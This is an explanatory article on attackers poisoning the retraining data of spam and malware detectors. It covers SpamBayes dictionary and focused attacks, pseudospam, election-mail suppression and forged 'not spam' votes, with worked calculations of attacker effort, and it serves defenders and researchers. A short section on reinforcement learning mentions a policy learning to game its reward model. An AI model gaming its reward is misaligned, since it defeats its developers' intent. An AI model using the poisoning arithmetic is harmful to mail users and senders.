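# Attackers poisoning the retraining data of spam and malware detectors

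## How detectors are retrained and how attackers reach the training data

Most spam filters and malware detectors are classifiers, programs that learn to separate harmful mail or files from legitimate ones from examples labelled as spam or ham (legitimate mail), or as malicious or benign. Here, "detector" means any such trained classifier. Spammers and malware authors keep changing what they send, so a detector trained on old examples gets worse, and defenders regularly collect new examples and train a new version. Much of this new data comes from the people the detector is meant to stop. Anyone who can send mail, press a "not spam" button or upload a file to a public scanner can add to it. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this access poisoning, or a causative attack.

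The change that makes retraining necessary is called concept drift. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in what an input implies about its label. A new product name in spam is a change in the inputs. If a phrase that used to occur only in legitimate invoices starts to appear in phishing mail, the link between input and label has changed, and a detector can learn this only from newly labelled examples.

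How much detection declines without retraining depends on the data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test on BODMAS, a collection of timestamped malware. The experimenters trained one detector on only the first three months of data and retrained another every month. In the last two months, the static detector caught 96.2% of malware and the retrained one 99.5%, so the static detector missed more than seven times as much. Malware from families absent from the static detector's training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and in some months the detector caught only about 70% of it. On another dataset, which covered just four months, detection hardly changed.

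*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared static models with models retrained on every new batch and models retrained only when a statistical test detected drift. Both kinds of retraining gave much higher accuracy than none. The models distinguished families of Android malware, which differs somewhat from detecting malware, but the benefit of retraining is consistent with the BODMAS result.

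*Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse* (Bursztein, 2018) reports Google's finding that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those it had blocked the day before. Google elsewhere puts the figure for malicious documents at 63%. Gmail blocked all of these files, so neither number measures evasion, and Bursztein adds that most were variations on recent attacks. Better models may need retraining less often. In the text-message experiments of *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), older classifiers degraded badly on newer spam, while the language model Mixtral lost some performance but stayed fairly accurate.

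Learning algorithms usually assume that future data will resemble the training data. Continual retraining relaxes this assumption, but *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) pointed out early on that it also gives an adversary a chance to influence how the detector's rule changes.

### One retraining round

A retraining round has five steps: collection, labelling, training, testing and deployment. An outsider's reach is different at each.

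Collection is the most exposed step. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) considers an organisation that filters its users' mail with SpamBayes, a free statistical filter, and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everything they receive. A sender chooses every word in the body of a message but has less control over the rest. Mail relays add information on the way, and the sender cannot fully determine the route or arrival time (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011).

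For malware, one important collection point is VirusTotal, a public service that runs submitted files past more than 70 antivirus scanners and similar tools. Anyone can upload a file by hand or by script. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the results go to the participating security companies, which use them to improve their systems, and paying customers may receive the files themselves. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier work which found that malware authors often submit early versions of their products to public detection tools. Some of the files collected this way therefore come from attackers, whether or not they intended to poison the data.

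A label source is whatever decides that an example is good or bad. In webmail, users are part of that source. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* explains that when someone reports a message as spam, the company receives a copy and may analyse it. Users can correct mistakes with a "Not spam" button. Software also reviews these reports, and in December 2024 Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credited a new language model with reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Honest users disagree about what counts as spam. Bursztein notes that many Gmail users mark mailing lists they once joined as spam, so an odd label is weak evidence of an attack.

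Malware labels take more work to produce. An expert has to take the file apart, or someone has to run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) observes that neither method scales. Defenders who can label only a few files therefore choose the new ones whose labels would improve the detector most. *Trident* notes that they often do this by looking for files unlike the training data. In principle, this gives submitters some influence over what analysts examine, because an unusual file is more likely to be selected. Antivirus verdicts are easier to obtain but have their own weaknesses.

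Outsiders have no direct access to the training step. Engineers either discard the old model and train a new one on all the accumulated data, or continue training the existing model on the new labels. If they train a new model each time, a poisoned example does harm for as long as it stays in the data, whereas if they continue training the old one, the example's effect can persist in the model's parameters even after someone deletes it. Attackers may know the training algorithm. The source code of SpamBayes is public, and Huang and colleagues advise designers to generally assume that attackers have such knowledge.

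Before a new version goes live, engineers test it on examples with known labels. If those examples come from the same incoming stream as the training data, they can include the attacker's items and false labels, and a poisoned detector may score well. Once the new version is deployed, outsiders can watch what gets through, and its decisions affect the data collected for the next retraining. Huang and colleagues studied a network-traffic monitor that its operators retrain weekly after removing everything the current version has flagged. Whatever that version missed stays in the data and helps define "normal" for the next version.

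### Control over examples and control over labels

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the adversary can control some of the user's training data, which they called the contamination assumption. Their attacker may write any message body but not the headers, and the defender always trains on the attack messages as spam, so the attacker cannot choose the labels. The researchers regarded this labeling as a restriction on their attacks, since attack mail trained as ham could support stronger attacks that put spam into the inbox.

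Whether an attacker can also get labels changed depends on who assigns them. Huang and colleagues argue that users in a small organisation have no reason to corrupt their own filter and are hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. An attacker can more easily cause the opposite mistake, because a scrambled message with spam-like elements will probably be labelled as spam even if it advertises nothing. In webmail, however, the attacker can be a user. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammer groups have sent Gmail large numbers of false "not spam" reports.

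### The classification of attacks

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes in 2006. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined the scheme, which is still a convenient way to describe these attacks.

- Influence. A causative attack changes the data from which the detector learns. An exploratory attack, or evasion, leaves training alone and crafts inputs that the current detector misjudges.
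- Security violation. An integrity attack makes the detector let harmful items through. An availability attack makes it block legitimate items, until it is useless or a chosen item is lost.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns particular messages or files, an indiscriminate one a broad class of them. This axis is a sliding scale.

The axes are independent, which gives eight combinations, four of them causative. The 2010 paper illustrates all four with spam.

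In a targeted integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" might send harmless mail some weeks earlier that says "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words occur, so if the harmless one enters training as ham, the pitch will later look like ham too. The attack fails if the defender does not retrain before the campaign starts, and it is less likely to work if the pitch contains words such as "Viagra" that already point strongly to spam. An indiscriminate integrity attack suits a spammer who has many variants of a pitch and needs only one to pass the retrained filter.

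Availability attacks use mail that the defender correctly labels as spam. In a targeted attack, a company bidding for a contract can send the customer spam full of the names of a rival company, its products and its staff. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks the rival's bid. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker fills spam with a large part of the dictionary, and the filter then blocks so much ordinary mail that the user switches it off and sees all the spam again.

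Spammers routinely make exploratory attacks by misspelling telltale words or padding an advertisement with innocent ones. Such an attempt can become a causative attack without anybody intending it. If the filter catches an advertisement padded with "meeting", "invoice" and "regards", the message is correctly labeled as spam, and training on it makes each of those words look slightly more like spam. One message changes the filter very little, but a large campaign may change it more.

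A blocked message can still enter the training set. Nelson and colleagues considered several ways a defender might retrain. If the defender retrains on all mail, the attack mail is included. If people label the training set by hand, they still include the attack messages, correctly labeled as spam. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes makes the attack harder, though an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter misjudges and that also do damage in training. Where a system counts unreported inbox mail as ham, a padded advertisement that evades the filter also enters training with the wrong label if nobody reports it.

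### Measuring how much the attacker controls

The usual measure of an attacker's strength is the poisoning share, the fraction of the training set that the attacker supplied or altered. Theory suggests that small shares can matter. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. In general, such an attacker can prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε or lower if

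β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 1%, the threshold is just under 1% of the examples. This bound is for the worst case, in which the attacker also controls the labels, and does not measure how easily a real filter breaks.

An attacker's share of the training data also depends on whether one counts messages or words. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, 204 attack messages made up 2% of the training messages. Each contained a huge word list, and together they held 6.4 to 7 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker supplied more than 85% of the words.

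The share among examples close to a particular target can be different again. SpamBayes gives each word a score, which before smoothing is

(share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of ham containing it).

In an invented training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, the word "tensile" occurs in five ham messages and no spam, so its score is 0. If an attacker adds 50 spam messages that contain it, about 0.5% of the enlarged set, the score rises to 0.91, because 50 of the 55 messages containing the word are now the attacker's. If the same 50 messages instead contained a common word, found in 2,500 ham and 1,500 spam messages, its score would rise only from 0.375 to 0.380. Huang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the scores of rare words change easily and those of common words barely change. The next legitimate message is unlikely to contain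 any particular rare word but will probably contain several rare words, so an attacker without a specific target has reason to poison a great many of them.

Some attackers alter existing examples instead of adding new ones. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who insert a limited number of freely chosen examples from those who alter many or all examples by a limited amount, for instance by adding a little traffic to a monitored network every hour. In the second case, the share of examples poisoned could be 100% even if each changed only slightly, so the size of the alteration is a more useful measure.

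### A similar loop in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model, called the policy, by rewarding some of its outputs over others. When developers cannot write a rule for good outputs, they train a second model, the reward model, on judgements of outputs by people or another AI, and then train the policy to get higher scores from it. The policy may learn to produce outputs that score well but are not what the designers wanted. One remedy is a reward refresh, in which developers retrain the reward model during or between rounds of policy training, usually on new outputs from the policy. The policy then supplies examples to the model that scores it, much as a spammer supplies examples to a filter, although the policy need not intend to deceive and does not normally supply the labels.

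## Spam written to make a filter block legitimate mail

An availability attack on a spam filter needs no false labels, because a filter trained on correctly labelled spam can learn to treat the ordinary words in it as signs of spam. The best-studied target is SpamBayes, a free filter that Nelson and colleagues attacked in 2008.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The filter's precision, the share of messages it labeled spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", and he advised defenders to retrain their filters regularly. Nelson and colleagues later showed how much damage an attacker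 can do through retraining.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and elements of the header. It records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often and where. Each token w gets the raw spam score from the previous section, written here as P_S(w):

P_S(w) = u / (u + v)

Here u is the share of training spam that contains w, and v is the share of training ham that does. A token found only in ham scores 0 and one found only in spam scores 1. The formula gives spam and ham equal prior probability, whatever their proportions in the training set.

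A raw score means little for a word that has occurred only once or twice, so SpamBayes pulls it towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P_S(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, x is a prior guess at the score, and s is the weight of that guess. With the default values, x = 0.5 and s = 1, the guess counts for as much as one training message. A word that has appeared once, in a spam message, therefore scores 0.75 instead of 1. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, points out that this smoothing also keeps a word found only in ham from scoring exactly 0. Because the filter multiplies word scores, one word with a score of 0 could get a spam message into the inbox.

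To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

F is the chi-square cumulative distribution function with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of tokens used. S is close to 1 when the tokens indicate spam, and H is close to 1 when they indicate ham. By default, SpamBayes calls a message ham if its score I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Some mail programs leave unsure messages in the inbox, and others move them to a separate folder. Nelson and colleagues consider marking ham as unsure nearly as bad for the user as marking it as spam, because a filter that is unsure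 about every message doesn't save the user any time.

### What a hundred attack messages change

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. The word "turbine" occurs in 20 ham messages and one spam message, and "meeting" occurs in 1,000 ham and 50 spam messages. Both words have the same raw score. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing both words, and the defender trains on them as spam.

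| Word | Ham containing it | Spam containing it, before and after | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turbine | 20 | 1, then 101 | 0.048 | 0.83 |
| meeting | 1,000 | 50, then 150 | 0.048 | 0.13 |

"Turbine" used to be a sign of legitimate mail and is now a fairly strong sign of spam, while "meeting" is still a clear sign of legitimate mail. Smoothing barely helps, because the evidence from 121 messages containing a word far outweighs the prior guess. The smoothed score of "turbine" is also 0.83.

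The effect on a whole message depends on how many of its words appear in the attack messages. For example, a very short message might have only two words that count toward its score, each with the same history as "turbine". Before the attack, the message scores 0.02 and the filter classifies it as ham. If the attack messages contain one of the two words, the score rises to 0.38 and the filter classifies the message as unsure. If they contain both, the score rises to 0.91, just past the threshold for spam.

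The scores of words that the attacker leaves out fall slightly. A hundred more spam messages without "turbine" would make the word a little rarer in spam, lowering its raw score from 0.048 to 0.047. Graham-Cumming had tried this kind of dilution to get spam delivered. Using a different word-counting filter, which retrained on its own verdicts, he added up to 341,700 spam messages, each containing a single random eight-letter string. The filter's catch rate for real spam fell from 99.80% to under 97%, so the 341,700 extra messages got 101 of 3,417 real ones through. Raising the scores of chosen words takes far fewer messages.

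### Two attacks from one calculation

Nelson and colleagues described two ways to choose the words. Their dictionary attack, which is the indiscriminate attack from the previous section, puts a huge word list in every message. Their focused attack, which is the targeted one, uses only words likely to occur in the mail the attacker wants the filter to block.

Both follow from the same calculation. Let p be what the attacker knows about the victim's next legitimate message, written as a probability for each word that the message will contain it. The attacker looks for the attack message a that gives the next message m the highest expected spam score:

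maximise over a: E[I_a(m)], with m drawn from p

I_a is the scoring function after the defender has trained on the attack a. In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack changes only that word's score, and raising a word's score does not lower the score of a message that contains it. Adding words therefore cannot hurt the attacker, which makes the attacker's problem easy to solve.

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would do best to include every possible token in the spam. No real message could hold them all, so a dictionary of the victim's language is a practical substitute. An attacker who knows the exact target message needs only the words in it, which raise its spam score as much as the full list would and fit into an email of normal size. Most attackers would have partial knowledge, such as the jargon of the victim's trade or the names of a rival firm's staff.

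Nelson's thesis adds that the attacks are optimal only for a simplified version of the filter. One complication is the assumption that spam and ham are equally common. If the training set contains far more spam than ham, including a word in the attack can leave it with a lower score than omitting it would. With the default settings, this requires at least seven times as much spam as ham, and more if the attacker sends more than one message. The other complication is that the filter ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. If the only word that counts in a message scores 0.95, and the attack raises a second word from 0.5 to 0.65, the second word starts to count as weak evidence and the message score drops from 0.95 to 0.91. Finding the best word list with such effects included is a hard combinatorial problem, but the experiments suggest that attackers don't need the exact answer.

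### Results of the dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues drew their mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which has 92,189 messages. Its ham, or legitimate mail, comes largely from the archive of the energy company Enron, and its compilers took care that no obvious artefacts gave away the added spam. For the main test, the researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack messages in growing numbers. When 101 attack messages, 1% of the training mail, were built from a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. Nelson's thesis reports nearly the same figure and compares four word lists.

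| Word list in each attack message | Ham misclassified at a 1% poisoning share |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| Usenet, 90,000 most frequent words | 37% |
| Usenet, 25,000 most frequent words | 19% |
| Aspell English dictionary, 98,568 words | 18% |

The choice of words matters more than their number. The short Usenet list did as much damage as a dictionary four times its size. Usenet posts contain slang, misspellings and other strings that people use in email but dictionaries omit. The long Usenet list shared about 26,600 tokens with the test corpus, while the dictionary shared only about 16,100.

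The attack messages are enormous, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, so a 1% share is larger than it sounds. At a 2% share, even the short Usenet list supplied 1.8 times as many words as all the original mail, and the longer lists supplied still more. A defender might refuse to train on very long messages, since fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the corpus exceeded 5,000 tokens. Nelson answers that the corpus is missing many attachments, so real mail may be longer, and that an attacker can split the list over several messages.

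Splitting the list, however, takes many more messages. With a limit of 5,000 words per message, one copy of the 90,000-word list takes 18 messages. To put every word into 101 spam messages, the attacker would have to send 1,818, which is about 15% of the enlarged training set instead of 1%. The attack remains possible, but a surge of that size is easier to notice.

A dictionary attack helps a spammer only if the user gives up on the filter or has to search the spam folder for lost mail. In a smaller test with about 1,000 training messages, the clean filter recognised 97% of ham and 80% of spam. When Usenet attack messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter recognised 47% of ham, marking 24% as spam and 29% as unsure, while it recognised 99% of spam. The experiments did not measure how often users would give up on the filter or search the spam folder.

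### Results of the focused attack

To test the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 5,000 messages, picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and sent 300 attack messages against each. They simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker correctly guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

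Nelson's later experiments found a much stronger effect. He used only targets with more than 100 tokens and gave the attacker an exact fraction of each target's words, to reduce the role of luck in guessing. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages containing half of the target's words were enough to get the target marked as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. A further test, with about ten attack messages (1%) in training sets of about 1,000, showed that the outcome depends on what the attacker knows.

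| Share of the target's words known | Still ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows a third of the target message's words can usually make the filter unsure about it, but must know most of them to send it to the spam folder. The seriousness of the results in the middle rows therefore depends on whether the mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, where the victim will still see the rival's bid.

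The focused attack is also harder to spot than the dictionary attack. Nelson's attack messages were about as long as ordinary mail, and an attacker can add unrelated words to hide their purpose without weakening the effect on the target.

### Did spammers use it?

The paper prompted a short discussion on the SpamBayes mailing list. Mason (2008), a co-author of the 2004 experiment, noted that the attack closely resembled the earlier one and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how large the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. He also thought it might be worth implementing the paper's Reject On Negative Impact defence, which discards training messages that make a trial filter worse. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained the filter by hand.

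Nelson reports some contrary evidence. His colleagues had received messages, dated between 2006 and 2010, that consisted of long strings of unusual words (one subject line was "commodious delouse corpsman") and advertised nothing. He considers this strong evidence that some were attacks on a filter, but nobody had seen them in the numbers needed to poison a large service such as Gmail. Such messages might also have been failed advertisements or attempts to find out which words get through. Mason's observation fits spammers' incentives, because most spammers want their own messages delivered and gain little from blocking somebody else's. Fewer people have a reason to suppress a particular message, and their attacks would be much less visible.

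### Suppressing election mail

An election can give an attacker a reason to block legitimate mail. *Reverse Bayesian poisoning* (Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, 2017) tested whether an attacker could keep people from voting by training their spam filters to block the invitation. The test used Helios, an online voting system that lets voters verify that it counted their ballots correctly. Helios emails each voter a link, a voter ID and a password, and a voter who misses that email cannot vote. The system takes no further action when someone does not vote, so a lost invitation looks the same as a decision to abstain.

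An attacker targeting Helios mail knows much of each message in advance, because Helios builds its emails from fixed templates. The researchers wrote 50 attack messages by alternating words from the templates with words typical of spam. Each was 115 words long, the average length of a genuine Helios email. They then trained Bogofilter, a free filter that works on similar principles to SpamBayes, on ordinary mail from the Enron collection mixed with spam. They added the attack messages one at a time, labelled as spam, and checked after each how the filter scored 12 genuine emails from four invented elections.

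The scores rose sharply after only a few attack messages. Some of the election emails scored above 0.99, Bogofilter's strict default threshold for spam. A larger set of clean training mail made the attack less effective, but even with the full collection, fewer than 50 attack messages were sometimes enough. Fifty of these messages contain 5,750 words in total, fewer than a tenth of the words in a single message of the Usenet dictionary attack, so the objection about sheer volume does not apply here.

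The experiment tested the filter but not the behavior of voters or election officials. Jonker and colleagues assumed that the victim marks every attack message as spam, though Bogofilter can also do this itself if it is set to train on its own verdicts. The attack could change an election only if voters didn't notice that their credentials were missing, officials didn't remind them to check their spam folders, and nobody repeated the vote when a lost invitation turned up. Simple measures would defeat it, such as adding the election address to a list of approved senders or announcing by text message that the credentials have been sent.

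### When the attack mail enters training as ham

All the attacks so far make a filter too strict. If the attacker can get messages into the training set labeled as ham, the same arithmetic makes the filter too lenient. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an attack of this kind to the first two, and Nelson's thesis describes it in detail under the name pseudospam.

A pseudospam message combines the body of a legitimate message, such as text from a newspaper article or a real email, with headers like those the spammer will later use for advertisements. It sells nothing, so some users will not mark it as spam. If it then enters the training set as legitimate mail, the filter learns to associate the tokens in its headers with legitimate mail. When the spammer later sends real advertisements with similar headers, those tokens make the filter more likely to let them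 through.

In Nelson's test, SpamBayes at first failed to recognise about 10% of the target spam. After training on a few hundred pseudospam messages as ham, it marked more than 80% of the target spam as ham or unsure. The thesis equates "a few hundred" with 1% of the training set, but 1% of 10,000 is only 100, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. The filter handled other mail about as well as before, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything until the advertisements arrived.

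If users recognise the pseudospam and label it as spam, the attack fails for the chosen headers but still makes the filter worse at catching ordinary spam. The share of ordinary spam that the filter missed or was unsure about rose to nearly 15%. A likely reason is that hundreds of spam messages without the usual sales vocabulary make that vocabulary look less typical of spam.

Nelson considers pseudospam less plausible than the other two attacks because it depends on users labeling mail carelessly. The attack doesn't need careless users if some users deliberately give false labels, as in mass "not spam" reports.

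### From SpamBayes to layered filters

Nelson and colleagues expected their attacks to work on Bogofilter and on the learning component of SpamAssassin, because these differ from SpamBayes mainly in how they split mail into tokens. The Helios experiment supports this for Bogofilter. SpamAssassin, however, adds the learned score to the results of many hand-written rules, and other filters also check links against lists of known spam sites or block senders with a bad record. Poisoned word scores are only part of the evidence in such a filter, so they can still push a borderline message into the spam folder but would not stop a message from an approved sender.

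A larger training set protects common words much better than rare ones. A provider might train one filter for all its customers on a thousand times as much mail, five million spam and five million ham messages. If "turbine" is proportionally as frequent as before, in 20,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages, then 100 attack messages raise its raw score only from 0.048 to 0.052. A dictionary attack would need about a thousand times as many messages to have the same effect as before. But if a word occurs in only 20 ham messages and one spam message in the whole collection, as the name of a small company might, the same 100 messages still raise its score to 0.83. A large shared filter therefore weakens the focused attack much less than the dictionary attack, at least against the part of the filter that counts words.

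Neural network filters do not keep a separate score for each word. Training on one message changes parameters that affect how the filter scores many others, so an attacker cannot find the best word list by considering each word separately. The percentages measured on SpamBayes do not transfer to these filters. An attacker can still put chosen words into the training data by sending spam that contains them, even if the spam is labelled correctly.

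None of these experiments used a large provider's live filter. Jonker and colleagues chose not to test their attack on Gmail because real elections use Helios, and the test might have trained Gmail to block genuine invitations, with no adequate way to reverse the damage. They also noted that an attacker could target such a provider without involving any victims, by opening an account, sending the attack messages to it and reporting them as spam.

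## False "not spam" reports and other forged feedback

Spammers who control accounts at a webmail provider can use them to mark their own mail as legitimate. The pseudospam attack in the previous section required a harmless-looking message that careless users would fail to report. With these accounts, spammers can send the real advertisement instead.

### How a click becomes a label

According to *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, Gmail counts the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an IP address or a domain. The counts combine the filter's verdicts with users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Gmail computes a reputation score from these counts and immediately labels mail from senders with very low scores as spam. The component that learns new filtering rules also relies heavily on users' clicks for its training labels. One click can therefore affect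 both the sender's reputation, which sometimes changes very quickly, and the next version of the classifier.

*Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarises an earlier, more detailed paper by Taylor. A sender's reputation is a percentage, with 0% for one that sends only spam. In Metro's example, mail from senders below 5% counts as spam, mail from senders above 80% counts as legitimate, and a statistical filter judges the rest. Google has surely changed the details since then, but its *Email sender guidelines* still warned in 2024 that spam reports can lower a domain's reputation. They also explain that recipients can mark valid mail as not spam, so that later messages from the sender should reach the inbox.

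Most users report a message only when they think the filter has made a mistake, and many never do, so the provider has to guess the labels of most messages. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, a provider that counts unreported mail as ham could mislabel most copies in its training data. "Not spam" reports are rarer than spam reports, because many users hardly ever look in their spam folder. Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied a sample of reports from a large provider with about 1.5 million spam reports a day and only 30,000 "not spam" reports. There are therefore few honest "not spam" reports to outweigh forged ones.

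A forged report changes a message's label but not its content. Suppose "replica" occurs in 1,000 of 5,000 spam messages and 5 of 5,000 ham messages, which gives it a raw SpamBayes score of 0.995. If forged votes relabel 500 of those spam messages as ham, the score falls to 0.55, close to neutral. Adding 500 new ham messages that contain the word would lower it only to 0.69, because all 1,000 original messages would still be labeled spam. A defender can find evidence of the attack in who voted and how, but not by searching for strange wording or enormous word lists, because the relabeled advertisements look like any other spam.

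### Vote gaming at Hotmail, Gmail and elsewhere

In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others, alleging that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that, according to the complaint, the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly presented the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that the mail wasn't spam, and Microsoft unblocked it. If Microsoft's allegations are accurate, the forged votes misled its staff as well as its filter.

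Spammers could also cast false "not spam" votes without hired labour. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider. It found spammers using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which it called a vote gaming attack. Because of these votes, the provider mislabelled spam as legitimate, and the IP addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer.

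Ramachandran and colleagues looked for the compromised accounts by clustering, or grouping accounts that behave alike. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, explains that group behaviour is useful evidence because a bot cannot act independently of the other bots in its network. If one account moves an advertisement out of the spam folder, its owner may want the product. Thousands of accounts that keep doing this for mail from the same senders are much harder to explain innocently.

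Earlier detection methods focused on accounts that sent spam. *BotGraph*, for example, dealt with bots that had created millions of free accounts and sent billions of messages from them. A patented method, *Graph Based Bot-User Detection*, starts with a few suspicious accounts and looks for others that send mail from the same computers. An account that only votes has no outgoing mail for such a method to examine. An account that spammers took over from a real person may also have a long history of normal use.

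The new method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Ramachandran and colleagues describe it as nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods, which were designed to find accounts that send spam. If 0.17% is the share of innocent accounts that the method flags, running it on 100 million innocent accounts would still wrongly flag 170,000 of them.

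Bursztein describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier with mass "not spam" reports between late November 2017 and early 2018. He attributes such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups and writes that Google sees them regularly. He gives no figures for their effect on the filter. The four cases are only those that Google noticed, so they are better evidence that spammers consider the attack worthwhile than of how often it works.

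### How many accounts an attacker needs

Suppose 2,000 honest recipients report a campaign as spam and 40 report it as legitimate, which is the 50-to-1 ratio in the data of Zheleva and colleagues. The provider scores the campaign by the share of reports that call it legitimate, here about 2%, and uses the cut-offs that Metro mentions. If the attacker adds n forged "not spam" reports, the share becomes

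(40 + n) / (2,040 + n).

The attacker can send many copies of the campaign to each of their own accounts. In the table below, each account reports 50 copies if the provider has no cap. With a cap, the provider counts only one report per account for each campaign.

| Result for the attacker | Forged reports | Accounts without a cap | Accounts with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share reaches 5%, and automatic blocking ends | 66 | 2 | 66 |
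| "Not spam" reports outnumber spam reports | 1,961 | 40 | 1,961 |
| The share reaches 80%, the level for automatic delivery | 7,960 | 160 | 7,960 |

The cap makes the attack much more work for someone who has to open every account by hand. It is a smaller obstacle to someone with a botnet, since 7,960 accounts are less than 1% of the number Ramachandran and colleagues found. The outcome in the first row may also be enough for the attacker, because a campaign that escapes automatic blocking might still get past the statistical filter.

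The example counts only user reports, but Gmail's reputation scores also include the filter's own verdicts. If the filter had already classified 100,000 copies as spam and each verdict counted as much as a vote, the attacker would need 5,329 forged reports instead of 66 to reach the 5% mark. Once the filter moves a campaign to the spam folder, honest users have little reason to report it, so recent votes may come almost entirely from the attacker. When the campaign returns to inboxes, honest complaints start again. The attacker therefore mainly gains time rather than permanent approval, which fits the finding that vote gaming let spammers use their IP addresses for longer.

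A provider can also give more weight to people who have reported accurately before. Zheleva and colleagues designed a system in which every reporter has a trust score between 0 and 1. It rises when the reporter is among the first to flag a message that trusted users then identify as spam, and falls when the reporter calls such a message legitimate:

after a correct spam report: new trust = old trust + α(1 − old trust)

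after a false "not spam" report: new trust = old trust − β · old trust

The system raises an account's score at most once per period but lowers it after every false report. If the period is a day and α is 0.1, a new account needs at least 22 days of correct reports to reach a score of 0.9.

The simulation had 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The malicious users reported more actively than the others and had a 30% chance of reporting correctly. When users gained trust slowly and lost it quickly (α = 0.1, β = 0.9), the trusted group included no malicious users but excluded 22% of the honest ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the group included all the honest users, but 14% of its members were malicious.

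Attackers can get around such a system by correctly reporting other people's spam until their accounts are trusted, then using that trust to help their own campaigns. Rewarding the first reporters is also risky, because spammers know about their own campaigns before anyone else does. Zheleva and colleagues found that malicious users who usually reported correctly could enter the trusted group even under the strict settings, but judged that the provider could limit the damage unless malicious users held most of its accounts.

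### False complaints against innocent senders

Attackers can also use the "Report spam" button to harm a sender who has done nothing wrong. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and distinguishes it from attempts to get spam delivered. False "not spam" reports are an integrity attack, whereas false complaints are usually a targeted availability attack. These complaints serve the same purpose as spam filled with a rival's product names, but the attacker doesn't have to write anything.

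Bursztein's examples come from outside email. In 2017 a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the app stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Some attackers want revenge, and in many cases he has seen, attackers gave fake likes to other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or get the innocent owners punished. A provider therefore can't assume that whoever benefits from fake feedback paid for it.

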